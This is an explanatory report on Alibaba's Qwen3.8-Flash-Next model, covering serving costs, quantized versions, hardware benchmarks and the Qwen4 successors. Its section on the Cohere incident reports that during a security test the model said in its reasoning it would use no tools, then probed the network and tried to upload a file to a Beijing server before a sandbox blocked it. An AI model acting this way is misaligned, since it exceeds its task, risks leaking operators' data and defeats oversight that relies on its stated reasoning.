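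Alibaba's real costs are probably higher, because export controls restrict its access to chips like these. SemiAnalysis also ran the model in a compressed four-bit format, and the estimates don't cover training, staff or servers that sit idle at night. A company can charge more than it spends on running the machines and still lose money after its other costs.

SemiAnalysis credits the sparse attention and the n-gram table, both new in this model, for the low cost. But multi-token prediction, which Qwen already had in Qwen3-Next, has the largest effect on measured speed. Software also matters a great deal. The GB300 figure was 57% lower than SemiAnalysis's own 9 October result for the same model on the same system.

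Alibaba's prices are weaker evidence. Flash-Next activates 35% as many parameters as Qwen3.7-Plus, and Qwen3.8-Flash costs 40% as much for input and 34% as much for output on requests of up to 256,000 tokens. This is roughly what we would expect if Alibaba based its prices on computation. The lack of a surcharge for long inputs may not be due to the sparse attention, because Qwen3.8-Max uses the older architecture and has no surcharge either.

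The argument that Alibaba is subsidizing the price rests mostly on motive. Bloomberg described the model as a lower-priced platform meant to drive adoption of Qwen worldwide, and a company with that aim may accept thin margins or losses for a while. Alibaba said at launch that inference costs had fallen sharply but gave no figure.

Independent hosts' prices would help show whether Alibaba is selling below cost, because a company that only rents out the model has little reason to sell at a loss for long. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, lists Flash-Next from $0.12 for input and $0.40 for output. Those are almost exactly Alibaba's Beijing prices converted into dollars, so the cheapest host on the list may be Alibaba.

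## Can people run it on their own hardware?

People have run Flash-Next on machines ranging from a 64 GB MacBook to servers with eight accelerators. The MacBook generated 36 tokens a second from a compressed copy, with part of the model left on its SSD. A desktop with 96 GB of memory and one gaming graphics card reached 52 tokens a second. In the available tests, four-bit versions lost little accuracy on short tasks. There is hardly any evidence on how the smallest versions handle long agent jobs.

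### How large are the files?

Qwen's original files use 16 bits for each of the model's 180 billion parameters and take up 360 GB. The same parameters would take up 180 GB at eight bits each and 90 GB at four.

Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantization. File sizes rarely equal the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, because publishers compress some parts of a model more than others. RadixArk, the company of SGLang's developers, stored the experts in four bits and the table in eight. rapid-mlx published a version for Macs, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-4bit*, and Atomic Chat, which makes a desktop app for running models, published several versions that mix bit widths.

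| Version | Experts | N-gram table | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's original | 16-bit | 16-bit | 360 GB |
| Qwen's FP8 version | 8-bit | 8-bit | 186 GB |
| lesj0610, NVFP4 | 4-bit | 16-bit | 186 GB |
| RadixArk, NVFP4 | 4-bit | 8-bit | 135 GB |
| rapid-mlx | 4-bit | 4-bit | 105 GB |
| Atomic Chat, 4.27 bits on average | 2-bit to 4-bit | 6-bit | 93 GB |
| Unsloth, smallest | nominally 1-bit | 4-bit | 72.5 GB |

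The "four-bit" file from lesj0610 is as large as Qwen's eight-bit one because it stores the table at 16 bits, which takes up 102 GB. The experts take up 68 GB and the remaining small parts 16 GB. The table in RadixArk's file is half as large, which accounts for the whole difference in size between the two NVFP4 files.

Unsloth's "1-bit" file averages about 3.3 bits per parameter, partly because of the width of the experts. The most compact formats in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, need rows whose length is a multiple of 256. One of the three matrices in each expert has rows of length 640, so it can't go below about four bits per parameter. Atomic Chat found that the software switches formats for that matrix without warning, so a user who asks for two bits gets more than four there.

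### Why is the model fast without being small?

A computer generating text for one user spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. For each token, it reads only the activated parameters, which at 16 bits take up about 12 GB for Flash-Next and 54 GB for Qwen3.8-27B. However, it still needs access to all of Flash-Next's experts.

Long texts widen the gap, because the 27B model also has to read its whole KV cache for each token. The tutorial site KGP Talkie calculated from the two models' configuration files that, with 262,144 tokens in the context, Flash-Next reads 11.5 GiB per token and the 27B model reads 66.4 GiB.

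Software doesn't always turn this into speed. On a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 256 GB of memory, rapid-mlx measured 26 tokens a second for Flash-Next and 40 for the 27B model, both at four bits and with short prompts. The 27B model's parameters take up about 15 GB, so the Mac was reading roughly 600 GB a second to run it. Flash-Next needed less than 100 GB a second, so memory bandwidth wasn't the limit. The more likely cause is that the code for the new layers isn't well optimized yet. With a 32,768-token prompt, the first token took 186 seconds with Flash-Next and 107 seconds with the 27B model.

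The 27B model also used only 16 GB of memory, compared with 103 GB for Flash-Next, so it is still the easier choice for someone with an ordinary gaming card.

### How does quantization work here?

NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, stores each parameter as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Sixteen neighbouring parameters share an eight-bit scale that multiplies these values, so each parameter takes up an average of 4.5 bits. If the scale is 0.01, a parameter of 0.023 becomes 0.02 and one of 0.047 becomes 0.04. When lesj0610 unpacked a sample of compressed experts and compared them with the originals, the errors were about 9% as large as the original parameters.

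AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also uses about four bits, but first rescales the weights that multiply the largest inputs, so that rounding them causes less error. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, the Hugging Face user yobo2u applied AWQ only to the routed experts. Standard SGLang can't load this version correctly, so yobo2u supplies a patch.

Unsloth's files use GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, and range from 1-bit to 16-bit. Unlike the NVFP4 and AWQ versions, they also compress most of the model outside the experts.

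The experts are the obvious part to compress because they hold 97% of the main model's parameters. Several smaller parts are riskier to compress. The indexer has only about 0.02 billion parameters, and rounding them could make the model read the wrong blocks of text. The gates of the residual stream have 0.6 billion and affect every layer. lesj0610 therefore left both at 16 bits, along with the routers, where an error can send a token to a different expert.

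The case for a 16-bit table is weaker. lesj0610 argues that compressing the table risks accuracy without making the model faster, because the table needs no multiplication. But Atomic Chat compared tables at 6 and 8.5 bits in otherwise identical files and found no difference larger than the measurement error. Unsloth compresses the table to as few as 4 bits, but says going lower would damage the model.

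Compressing only the experts saves much more space than time. By the parameter counts given earlier, generating each token at 16 bits requires reading about 13 GB of weights, including the vectors that score the next token. In RadixArk's version, the chosen routed experts shrink to 1.4 GB, but the rest still takes 8.5 GB. The file is 63% smaller, while the amount read per token falls by only about a quarter. A later NVFP4 build based on RadixArk's therefore stores most of the remaining parts at eight bits, which should lower the total to about 6 GB per token.

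### What happens when the table leaves the GPU?

Moving the n-gram table to ordinary memory frees a lot of GPU memory and costs almost no speed. LMSYS tested this in SGLang with the 16-bit model on four NVIDIA H200s. (A GPU is the usual kind of accelerator.)

| | Table on the GPUs | Table in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on each GPU | 83.91 GiB | 60.45 GiB |
| Room in the KV cache | 1.84 million tokens | 3.28 million tokens |
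| Change in throughput | – | −0.07% |

The extra room raises the capacity from seven full native windows to twelve. Four test prompts gave exactly the same output in both set-ups. LMSYS ran at most four requests at a time, so the test is limited evidence of how a busy server would perform, but each lookup is so small that heavy traffic shouldn't be much of a problem.

On smaller cards, the table has to be moved to ordinary memory. According to vLLM's recipe, four 80 GB H100s run out of memory at startup if the table stays on them, so vLLM moves it by default. primitive-ai, another publisher on Hugging Face, fitted an NVFP4 version onto a single 96 GB card this way, using 88,828 MiB of the card's memory and about 100 GB of ordinary memory for the table.

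Atomic Chat went a step further and left the table on the SSD. Its 85 GB file runs on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 64 GB of memory, because 39 GB of the file never has to be loaded. Each token needs 16 small reads from the table, each taking less than 0.1 milliseconds. Even if done one after another, the reads would take at most 1.6 of the 28 milliseconds the Mac spends on a token. Reads for common phrases are faster still, because the operating system keeps recently used parts of the file in memory.

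The same approach is slow for experts. At about four bits per weight, the routed experts for one token take 1.4 GB, so an SSD that reads 7 GB a second would limit the model to 5 tokens a second. Keeping the most frequently used experts in fast memory helps a little. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next cmf* describes a custom program that held about a quarter of the experts on a GPU limited to 16 GB and reached 7 tokens a second.

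### How fast is it on a server?

The highest published speed for one user is 540 tokens a second. LMSYS measured it by running RadixArk's four-bit version on four NVIDIA B200 accelerators, with multi-token prediction on and one request at a time. The main model accepted an average of 3.3 tokens per pass, so it ran about 164 times a second. The speed would be lower on text that is harder to predict, because the model would reject more of the drafted tokens.

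Older and cheaper hardware runs the model more slowly, but still fast enough to use comfortably. yobo2u ran the AWQ version on four A800s, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, and got 154 tokens a second for one user. With 32 simultaneous requests, the total rose to 1,829 tokens a second, or about 57 per request. A 131,000-token prompt took 14.6 seconds to process before the answer began.

vLLM's recipe also covers a single AMD MI355X, an accelerator with 288 GB of memory. With a four-bit version from AMD and prompts of 8,000 tokens, it generated 751 tokens a second for eight simultaneous requests and 1,282 for 32. For Huawei's Ascend chips, the recipe uses two servers with eight 64 GB accelerators each. One server processes prompts and the other generates the answers. The second takes more than an hour to start for the first time, because it has to compile code for the chips.

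The choice of format depends on the hardware. SemiAnalysis served the FP8 version on H200s because they are Hopper-generation chips, which have no circuits for NVFP4 arithmetic. Hopper chips can still run four-bit files. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-fp8* reports test results for an NVFP4 version on four H100s, which are also Hopper chips. The software presumably expands the four-bit numbers before multiplying them, so the format saves memory but not arithmetic.

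### What have hobbyists achieved?

KGP Talkie ran the best-documented desktop test on a machine with 96 GB of ordinary memory, first without a GPU and then with one RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB.

| | Processor only | With one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit version | 10.8 tokens a second | 52.0 |
| 2-bit version | 11.1 | 43.7 |

The model can run without fitting entirely on the card because only about 3.6 GiB of the 1-bit file consists of parameters that every token uses. The tester put these on the card, added as many experts as would fit, and left the table and the other experts in ordinary memory. Increasing the number of experts on the card by one more step cut the speed from 52 to 3.7 tokens a second without any error message, so users have to find the limit by trial and error.

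Unsloth suggests that it may matter relatively little whether the model runs from ordinary memory or a GPU's. KGP Talkie's nearly fivefold speedup contradicts that, at least for a desktop. The advice makes more sense for machines whose processor and GPU share one pool of fast memory, such as Macs and NVIDIA's DGX Spark.

Speed on Macs depends heavily on the program. nopmobiel's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-MLX-4bit* reports 61 tokens a second and a peak memory use of 104 GB on an M5 Max with 128 GB. The same model ran at 37 tokens a second in the chat window of LM Studio, a desktop app.

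The speedup from multi-token prediction varies widely. Vontra reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-MLX-oQ8-MTP* that it raised the speed of an eight-bit version from 19.5 to 35.7 tokens a second on an M3 Mac Studio. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX 4bit* reports a smaller increase on an M3 Ultra, from about 26 to 30. On one RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card, Unsloth measured 170 tokens a second with multi-token prediction and 100 without. Each drafted token may need different experts, which probably reduces the speedup.

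Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* reports 15 to 20 tokens a second across long contexts on an AMD machine with 128 GB of shared memory. MindStudio reports 55 to 61 tokens a second on four RTX 3090s, older gaming cards with 24 GB each. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen3.8-Flash-FP8 dual sparks*, a user fitted Qwen's official FP8 version onto two DGX Sparks, using 116 GB of memory on one and 121 GB on the other.

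### What went wrong at first?

llama.cpp didn't support the new architecture at launch. An early GGUF conversion by the Hugging Face user vumpt relied on code that the project had not yet merged. Atomic Chat then found that llama.cpp's automatic memory settings miscalculated the model's needs, so users had to turn them off.

On Macs, llama.cpp gives the GPU the whole of any file that contains data for it. If the n-gram table shares a file with other weights, the Mac tries to keep the table in memory too and can fail at the first token. Atomic Chat solved this by putting the table in a separate file.

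The first version of rapid-mlx, another Mac program, handled only text and had no multi-token prediction. It also briefly used 148 GB of memory while loading, more than a 128 GB machine has. Vontra warns that standard programs may not load a file that contains the drafting module, and nopmobiel warns that updating LM Studio may remove the extra code the model needs. On the AMD machine, Sleeping Robots needed a fix for hipCUB, AMD's library of basic GPU routines.

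Splitting every matrix across eight GPUs in vLLM fails with the official FP8 version because the slices don't fit its quantization blocks. The vLLM recipe instead has users place whole experts on each GPU. According to the recipe, its testers set the full native context window of 262,144 tokens but never sent a request that long.

### How much quality does compression cost?

Unsloth compared the predictions of its compressed files with those of the original model. The table shows how often both ranked the same next token highest, and the average KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

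| Unsloth version | File size | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit (smallest) | 72.5 GB | 77.3% | 0.396 |
| 2-bit | 78.9 GB | 82.7% | 0.225 |
| 3-bit | 90.0 GB | 88.3% | 0.107 |
| 4-bit | 111.3 GB | 92.3% | 0.047 |
| 5-bit | 158.3 GB | 93.7% | 0.030 |
| 6-bit | 169.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 |
| 8-bit | 188.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 |

Going from one bit to three adds 17.5 GB and 11 points of agreement, while going from four to eight adds 77 GB and less than two points. For someone with 96 GB, the 3-bit file is therefore a better choice than the 1-bit one if it leaves enough room for the context. Few people have a reason to go above four bits.

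The smallest version's top token differs from the original's for more than one token in five. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has many chances to make a mistake.

Careful compression can matter as much as the number of bits. Atomic Chat ran the original model on about 5 million tokens to find which weights matter most, then gave those weights more precision. Its improved version has a KL divergence of 0.084, down from 0.228 in the first. The page describes the two files as the same size, but its table lists the better one as 8 GB larger.

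Tests on actual tasks show little or no loss at four bits. NVIDIA compared its own NVFP4 version with Qwen's FP8 version on nine benchmarks. The four-bit version scored higher on five and lower on four, and its average was 0.6 points higher, which is surely noise. NVIDIA didn't include the 16-bit original, but according to SemiAnalysis, Qwen describes the FP8 version's performance as nearly identical to the original's.

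RadixArk compared its four-bit version with the 16-bit original. The four-bit version solved 97.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, within the original's range of 97.1% to 97.5%. On AIME 2026 it scored 98.75%, and the original scored 100%. The original's scores came from an earlier revision of the model, so the comparison is approximate. RadixArk also found that its version tends to write more than the original in long agent tasks. The extra text could cancel some of the speed gained from compression, and a test that counts only correct answers wouldn't measure it.

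The main evidence on the quality of the 1-bit Flash-Next's answers is KGP Talkie's comparison with Qwen3.8-27B. Flash-Next had a perplexity of 4.01, against 5.68 for a 4-bit 27B (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). It also got every problem it finished right, while a 1-bit 27B invented three scientists. This suggests that a heavily compressed large model can beat a lightly compressed small one, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can complete a long job. With both models at four bits and reasoning turned off, rapid-mlx found them level on small samples of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction tests.

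The biggest gap in the evidence is performance on long contexts. Atomic Chat measured its files on passages of 4,096 tokens, which barely use the indexer. In NVIDIA's comparison, the four-bit version did slightly better than FP8 on a long-document test, 74.1 to 71.9, but that version kept its attention layers at 16 bits. One user on Qwen's Hugging Face page called Unsloth's 4-bit version "terrible after 150k context". The cause could be the compression, llama.cpp's code or the model itself, and nobody there had compared Unsloth's version with the original on the same texts.

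Some versions have no quality measurements. lesj0610 checked that the compressed weights were complete and close to the originals, but never ran the model.

### Which version fits which machine?

Unsloth's smallest file needs about 44 GB of memory, even with its table on an SSD. The speeds listed are for one user unless otherwise noted.

| Hardware | Version | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook, M5 Max, 64 GB | Atomic Chat, 85 GB file with the table on SSD | 36 tokens a second |
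| Desktop, 96 GB, no GPU | 1-bit or 2-bit GGUF | 11 tokens a second |
| The same desktop with an RTX 5090 | 1-bit GGUF | 52 tokens a second |
| Mac, M5 Max, 128 GB | nopmobiel, 4-bit | 37 to 61 tokens a second |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | rapid-mlx, 4-bit | 20 to 26 tokens a second |
| One 96 GB NVIDIA card and over 100 GB of ordinary memory | primitive-ai, NVFP4 | fits, with the table in ordinary memory |
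| Two 64 GB GPUs and ordinary memory for the table | *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8*, 6-bit experts | full native window |
| Two DGX Sparks, 128 GB each | Qwen's FP8 | fits, with little memory to spare |
| Four A800s, 80 GB each | yobo2u, AWQ | 154 tokens a second |
| One AMD MI355X, 288 GB | AMD's 4-bit version | about 94 tokens a second for each of eight users |
| Four B200s | RadixArk, NVFP4 | 540 tokens a second |

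## How was it received, and did Qwen4 keep the architecture?

Developers liked Flash-Next mainly for its efficiency, and Qwen4 kept all the main parts of its architecture. The most serious complaint about Flash-Next came in October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. Alibaba launched the first Qwen4 model, the flagship Qwen4-Max, in November but did not release its weights. On 4 December it released the weights of a small Qwen4 model, under a much looser licence than Flash-Next's.

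### What did people make of Flash-Next?

Some of the praise was for the technical report. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 1/9의 학습 비용으로...* (2026), posted on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR the day after the release, argues that the model's scores matter less than how much performance Qwen got for the cost. It notes that the 28-page report gives the reasons for the design and experiments that test its parts. Qwen also reported some shortcuts that failed, which companies often leave out.

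TNW's main objection at launch was that all the numbers came from Alibaba. Artificial Analysis and Arena have since tested the model themselves, which answers the objection for the scores but not for the training cost. Alibaba doesn't seem to have replied to concerns about the licence or the model's long outputs, although its Qwen4 releases partly address both.

Alibaba also does not seem to have published a download count for Flash-Next, so the best evidence of its use is what others did with the model. At least ten companies and hobbyists published compressed copies. Arena's agent ranking used more than 8,700 sessions with it. By early December, researchers had published several studies of its sparse attention, cache and residual stream. This shows strong interest among developers, but not how many businesses use the model.

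### Did it try to send data to China?

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes an incident during Cohere's testing of Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which an AI agent does a security analyst's job. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the request.

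The incident worried companies that run open models on their own machines to keep their data private. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that such models can leak data even when run this way. Nick Frosst of Cohere said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

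Cohere's evidence is narrower than Frosst's statement. It concerns one Qwen model, which behaved this way in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere reran the prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere also sells models that compete with Qwen, so it had a commercial interest in the warning.

Still, even a rare fault matters at scale. If an agent makes 100 calls per job, a fault in just under one in 100,000 calls would affect almost one job in 1,000, so a company that ran 1,000 jobs a day could see an attempt nearly every day.

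*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that researchers, apparently including Nathan Lambert, quickly dismissed the idea that a Qwen model was spying when it tried to send a file from Canada to Beijing. They thought the behaviour was more likely a by-product of messy training. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default.

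This explanation fits the harmless text that the model tried to send, but nobody outside Alibaba can confirm it. Alibaba could check whether its training environments used that storage bucket. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the company was not immediately available for comment.

Critics also accused Cohere of steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred. Cohere had given the model the beginning of a network command to find out what had triggered the upload. This kind of test can show how the model finishes such a command, but not how often it would start one on its own. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang responded to the wider debate about intent, saying that a model's motivation is hard to determine and that Cohere's own models also pick up strange habits in training.

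Whatever the cause, a company that uses the model as an agent should block network connections the model doesn't need. Monitoring the written reasoning would not have been enough here, because the model ruled out the action in its reasoning and then took it anyway.

### Which parts did Qwen4-Max keep?

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, TechNode reported. Like Flash-Next, it accepts text, images and video.

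The most detailed account of its design is Park Junghwan's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), which summarizes Qwen's announcement and allows a part-by-part comparison with the preview.

| Part | Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (GDN) | three layers in four | three layers in four | same |
| Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) | one layer in four, blocks of four tokens | one layer in four, "micro-blocks" | same method, exact settings unknown |
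| Gated Residual | four branches with read and write gates | four branches with read and write gates | same layout, formulas undisclosed |
| N-gram embedding | 51 billion parameters at layer 2 | 328 billion parameters at layer 2 | same position, 6.4 times as large |
| Multi-token prediction | 4-billion-parameter module | included | size unknown |
| Activated parameters | 6 billion of 125 billion (4.8%) | 71 billion of 2.4 trillion (3.0%) | smaller share |
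| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extendable to a million | one million tokens | longer |
| Optimizer | Muon for most of the main model | unclear | unknown |
| Training tokens | about a third of its predecessor's | undisclosed | unknown |

Qwen credits improvements in both architecture and training optimization, but Park doesn't name an optimizer when describing the pre-training. Muon is the obvious guess, since Qwen had just built a training system around it.

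Qwen kept all of the preview's major components in Qwen4 and left the n-gram table at the second layer. Flash-Next's technical report is still the best public explanation of how these components work, because Qwen did not publish the detailed formulas or the number of training tokens for Qwen4-Max.

Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, misleadingly describes the n-gram parameters as a kind of cache that saves the results of repeated calculations. The model learns the values in the n-gram table during training and doesn't save anything there while it runs.

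### Did the design work at a larger scale?

According to Qwen, Qwen4-Max's pre-training had no loss spikes. Flash-Next had also trained without spikes, but its main network has 125 billion parameters, while Qwen4-Max's has 2.4 trillion, 19 times as many. The result is encouraging because a method that is stable at the smaller size can still fail at the larger one.

Qwen also compared the base model with Qwen3.8-Max's base model, which has a main network of the same size but uses the older architecture. It measured both in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. A lower number means the model predicts the text better.

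Qwen4-Max scored about 5% to 13% fewer bits per byte (lower is better) in knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics, although it activates 25% fewer parameters. Knowledge improved the most, from 0.560 to 0.486. At that level, the new model gives each correct byte about 5% more probability on average, or about 23% more for a sequence of four bytes.

These results don't isolate the effect of the architecture. Qwen may have used better data or trained the new model longer, and it ran the comparison on its own internal tests. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation behind Flash-Next's one-ninth figure without token counts. If both Max models had trained on the same number of tokens, the new one would have needed about three quarters of the computation.

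The finished model, Qwen4-Max, is strong but not the best overall. By Park's count, it came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Qwen published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the rest. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports mixed coding results. Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE 1.1, by 75.7 to 74.2, but scored only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 59.6.

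Qwen4-Max also used fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max, by 24% to 35% per task on Alibaba's Work360 test and, according to Deutscher, by 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The cost of a Work360 task fell by a larger percentage, partly because Alibaba also cut the price of cached input by 70%. Neither comparison covers Flash-Next's token use.

### Why did Alibaba keep the flagship's weights closed?

Alibaba has not given a reason. According to Park, Qwen's announcement doesn't mention releasing Qwen4-Max's weights. It describes Max only as the first Qwen4 model and promises to open smaller ones. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that small and medium-sized models would follow one after another.

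Most earlier Qwen flagships were also closed, although Stan contrasts the decision with them. DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had not opened the weights of any top-tier Qwen model since late 2025. Alibaba made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max in August and has now returned to its usual practice.

Alibaba announced new safeguards with Qwen4-Max. It kept training data for defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to make the model better at cyberattacks. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan presents these changes as following scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's report about Flash-Next.

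The safeguards don't explain why the weights are closed, because Alibaba could have used the same training for an open model. Removing attack data may even be more useful in an open model than teaching it to refuse, since users can often train refusals away but would have to supply the missing data themselves. DeepSeek has linked safety to open weights more explicitly, setting safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, according to a headline that appeared alongside TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

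A commercial motive for keeping the weights closed is plausible. Other companies can host an open model and compete with Alibaba on price. Alibaba already tried to limit this through the licences for both Qwen3.8-Max and Flash-Next, and keeping the weights closed prevents it completely.

Closed weights also make Qwen's claims harder to check. Outsiders could count Flash-Next's parameters, inspect its n-gram table and test what happened when they compressed or removed parts of the model, but they can only measure Qwen4-Max's answers, speed and price.

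### Which Qwen4 model can people download?

Less than three weeks later, on 4 December, Qwen kept at least part of its promise by open-sourcing Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters in its main network and activates about 3 billion per token. Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reported that developers, research institutions and companies worldwide could use it commercially for free under the Apache 2.0 licence. A small company can therefore host the model or build a coding assistant with it without Alibaba's permission, which it would need for Flash-Next.

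The new model also uses the preview's main ideas. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) describes the same four-branch stream and the same kind of n-gram table at layer 2. The table adds 20.5 billion parameters to the 35 billion in the model's name.

| Model | Main network | N-gram table | Table as a share of the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 20.5 billion | 59% |
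| Flash-Next | 125 billion | 51 billion | 41% |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 328 billion | 14% |

The table grows much more slowly than the main network. For each token, the small model fetches sixteen rows of 128 numbers and joins them into a vector of 2,048. The table's 20.5 billion parameters make about 10 million entries of that length, half as many as Flash-Next has by the same measure. Qwen doesn't give the vector length for Qwen4-Max, but 20 million entries of 16,384 numbers would fit the size of its table, as would 40 million of 8,192. This pattern is consistent with Qwen's earlier experiments, in which adding more entries soon stopped improving most benchmark scores.

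The new model has a native context window of more than a million tokens, about four times as long as Flash-Next's. Flash-Next did badly on the harder retrieval test beyond its native window, so the longer window could fix one of its main weaknesses if the new model can tell similar passages apart at that length.

The small Qwen4 model, 35B-A3B, seems to perform very well for its size. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* gives it a score of 61.8 on DeepSWE 1.1, compared with the 58.7 that Qwen reported for Flash-Next, which activates twice as many parameters. According to Labomaru's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026), merve and Yakefu's Hugging Face post *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026) rates it as comparable to Flash-Next or better on some tasks. Since the two models have nearly the same architecture, most of the improvement probably came from better training.

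The new model is also much easier to run. Unsloth's 3-bit versions need about 17 to 19 GB for the weights if the n-gram table stays on an SSD, whereas its smallest version of Flash-Next needs about 44 GB. Unsloth puts the table in a separate file, as Atomic Chat had done to get Flash-Next working on Macs.

TechNode reports that vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX all support the model. llama.cpp did not support Flash-Next at its release, so developers seem to have used the preview to prepare for Qwen4, as Qwen intended. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model had about 2,440 likes by 4 December, a sign of quick interest, though a like doesn't mean that someone has run the model.

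### Does the n-gram table separate knowledge from reasoning?

Kellogg is enthusiastic about the table because it could hold obscure facts in cheap memory and leave the reasoning to a small network. The main evidence for this is an experiment in which DeepSeek switched off the table in a trained Engram model. The model's scores fell by 56% to 71% on tests of factual recall, but by only 7% to 19% on reading comprehension.

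However, the separation is far from complete, since the model also lost 64% of its score on MATH, about as much as on the factual tests. Switching off part of a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, but not how well a model trained without it could do. When DeepSeek trained a comparable model without a table, it scored only 2.4 points lower on MATH.

Kellogg also suggests updating a model's knowledge by retraining only the table, so that a company could install or undo a change much as it would with a database. A study Kellogg cites tested this kind of update on a related model. The update preserved more of the model's mathematics and coding ability than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, but the model learned less of the new material.
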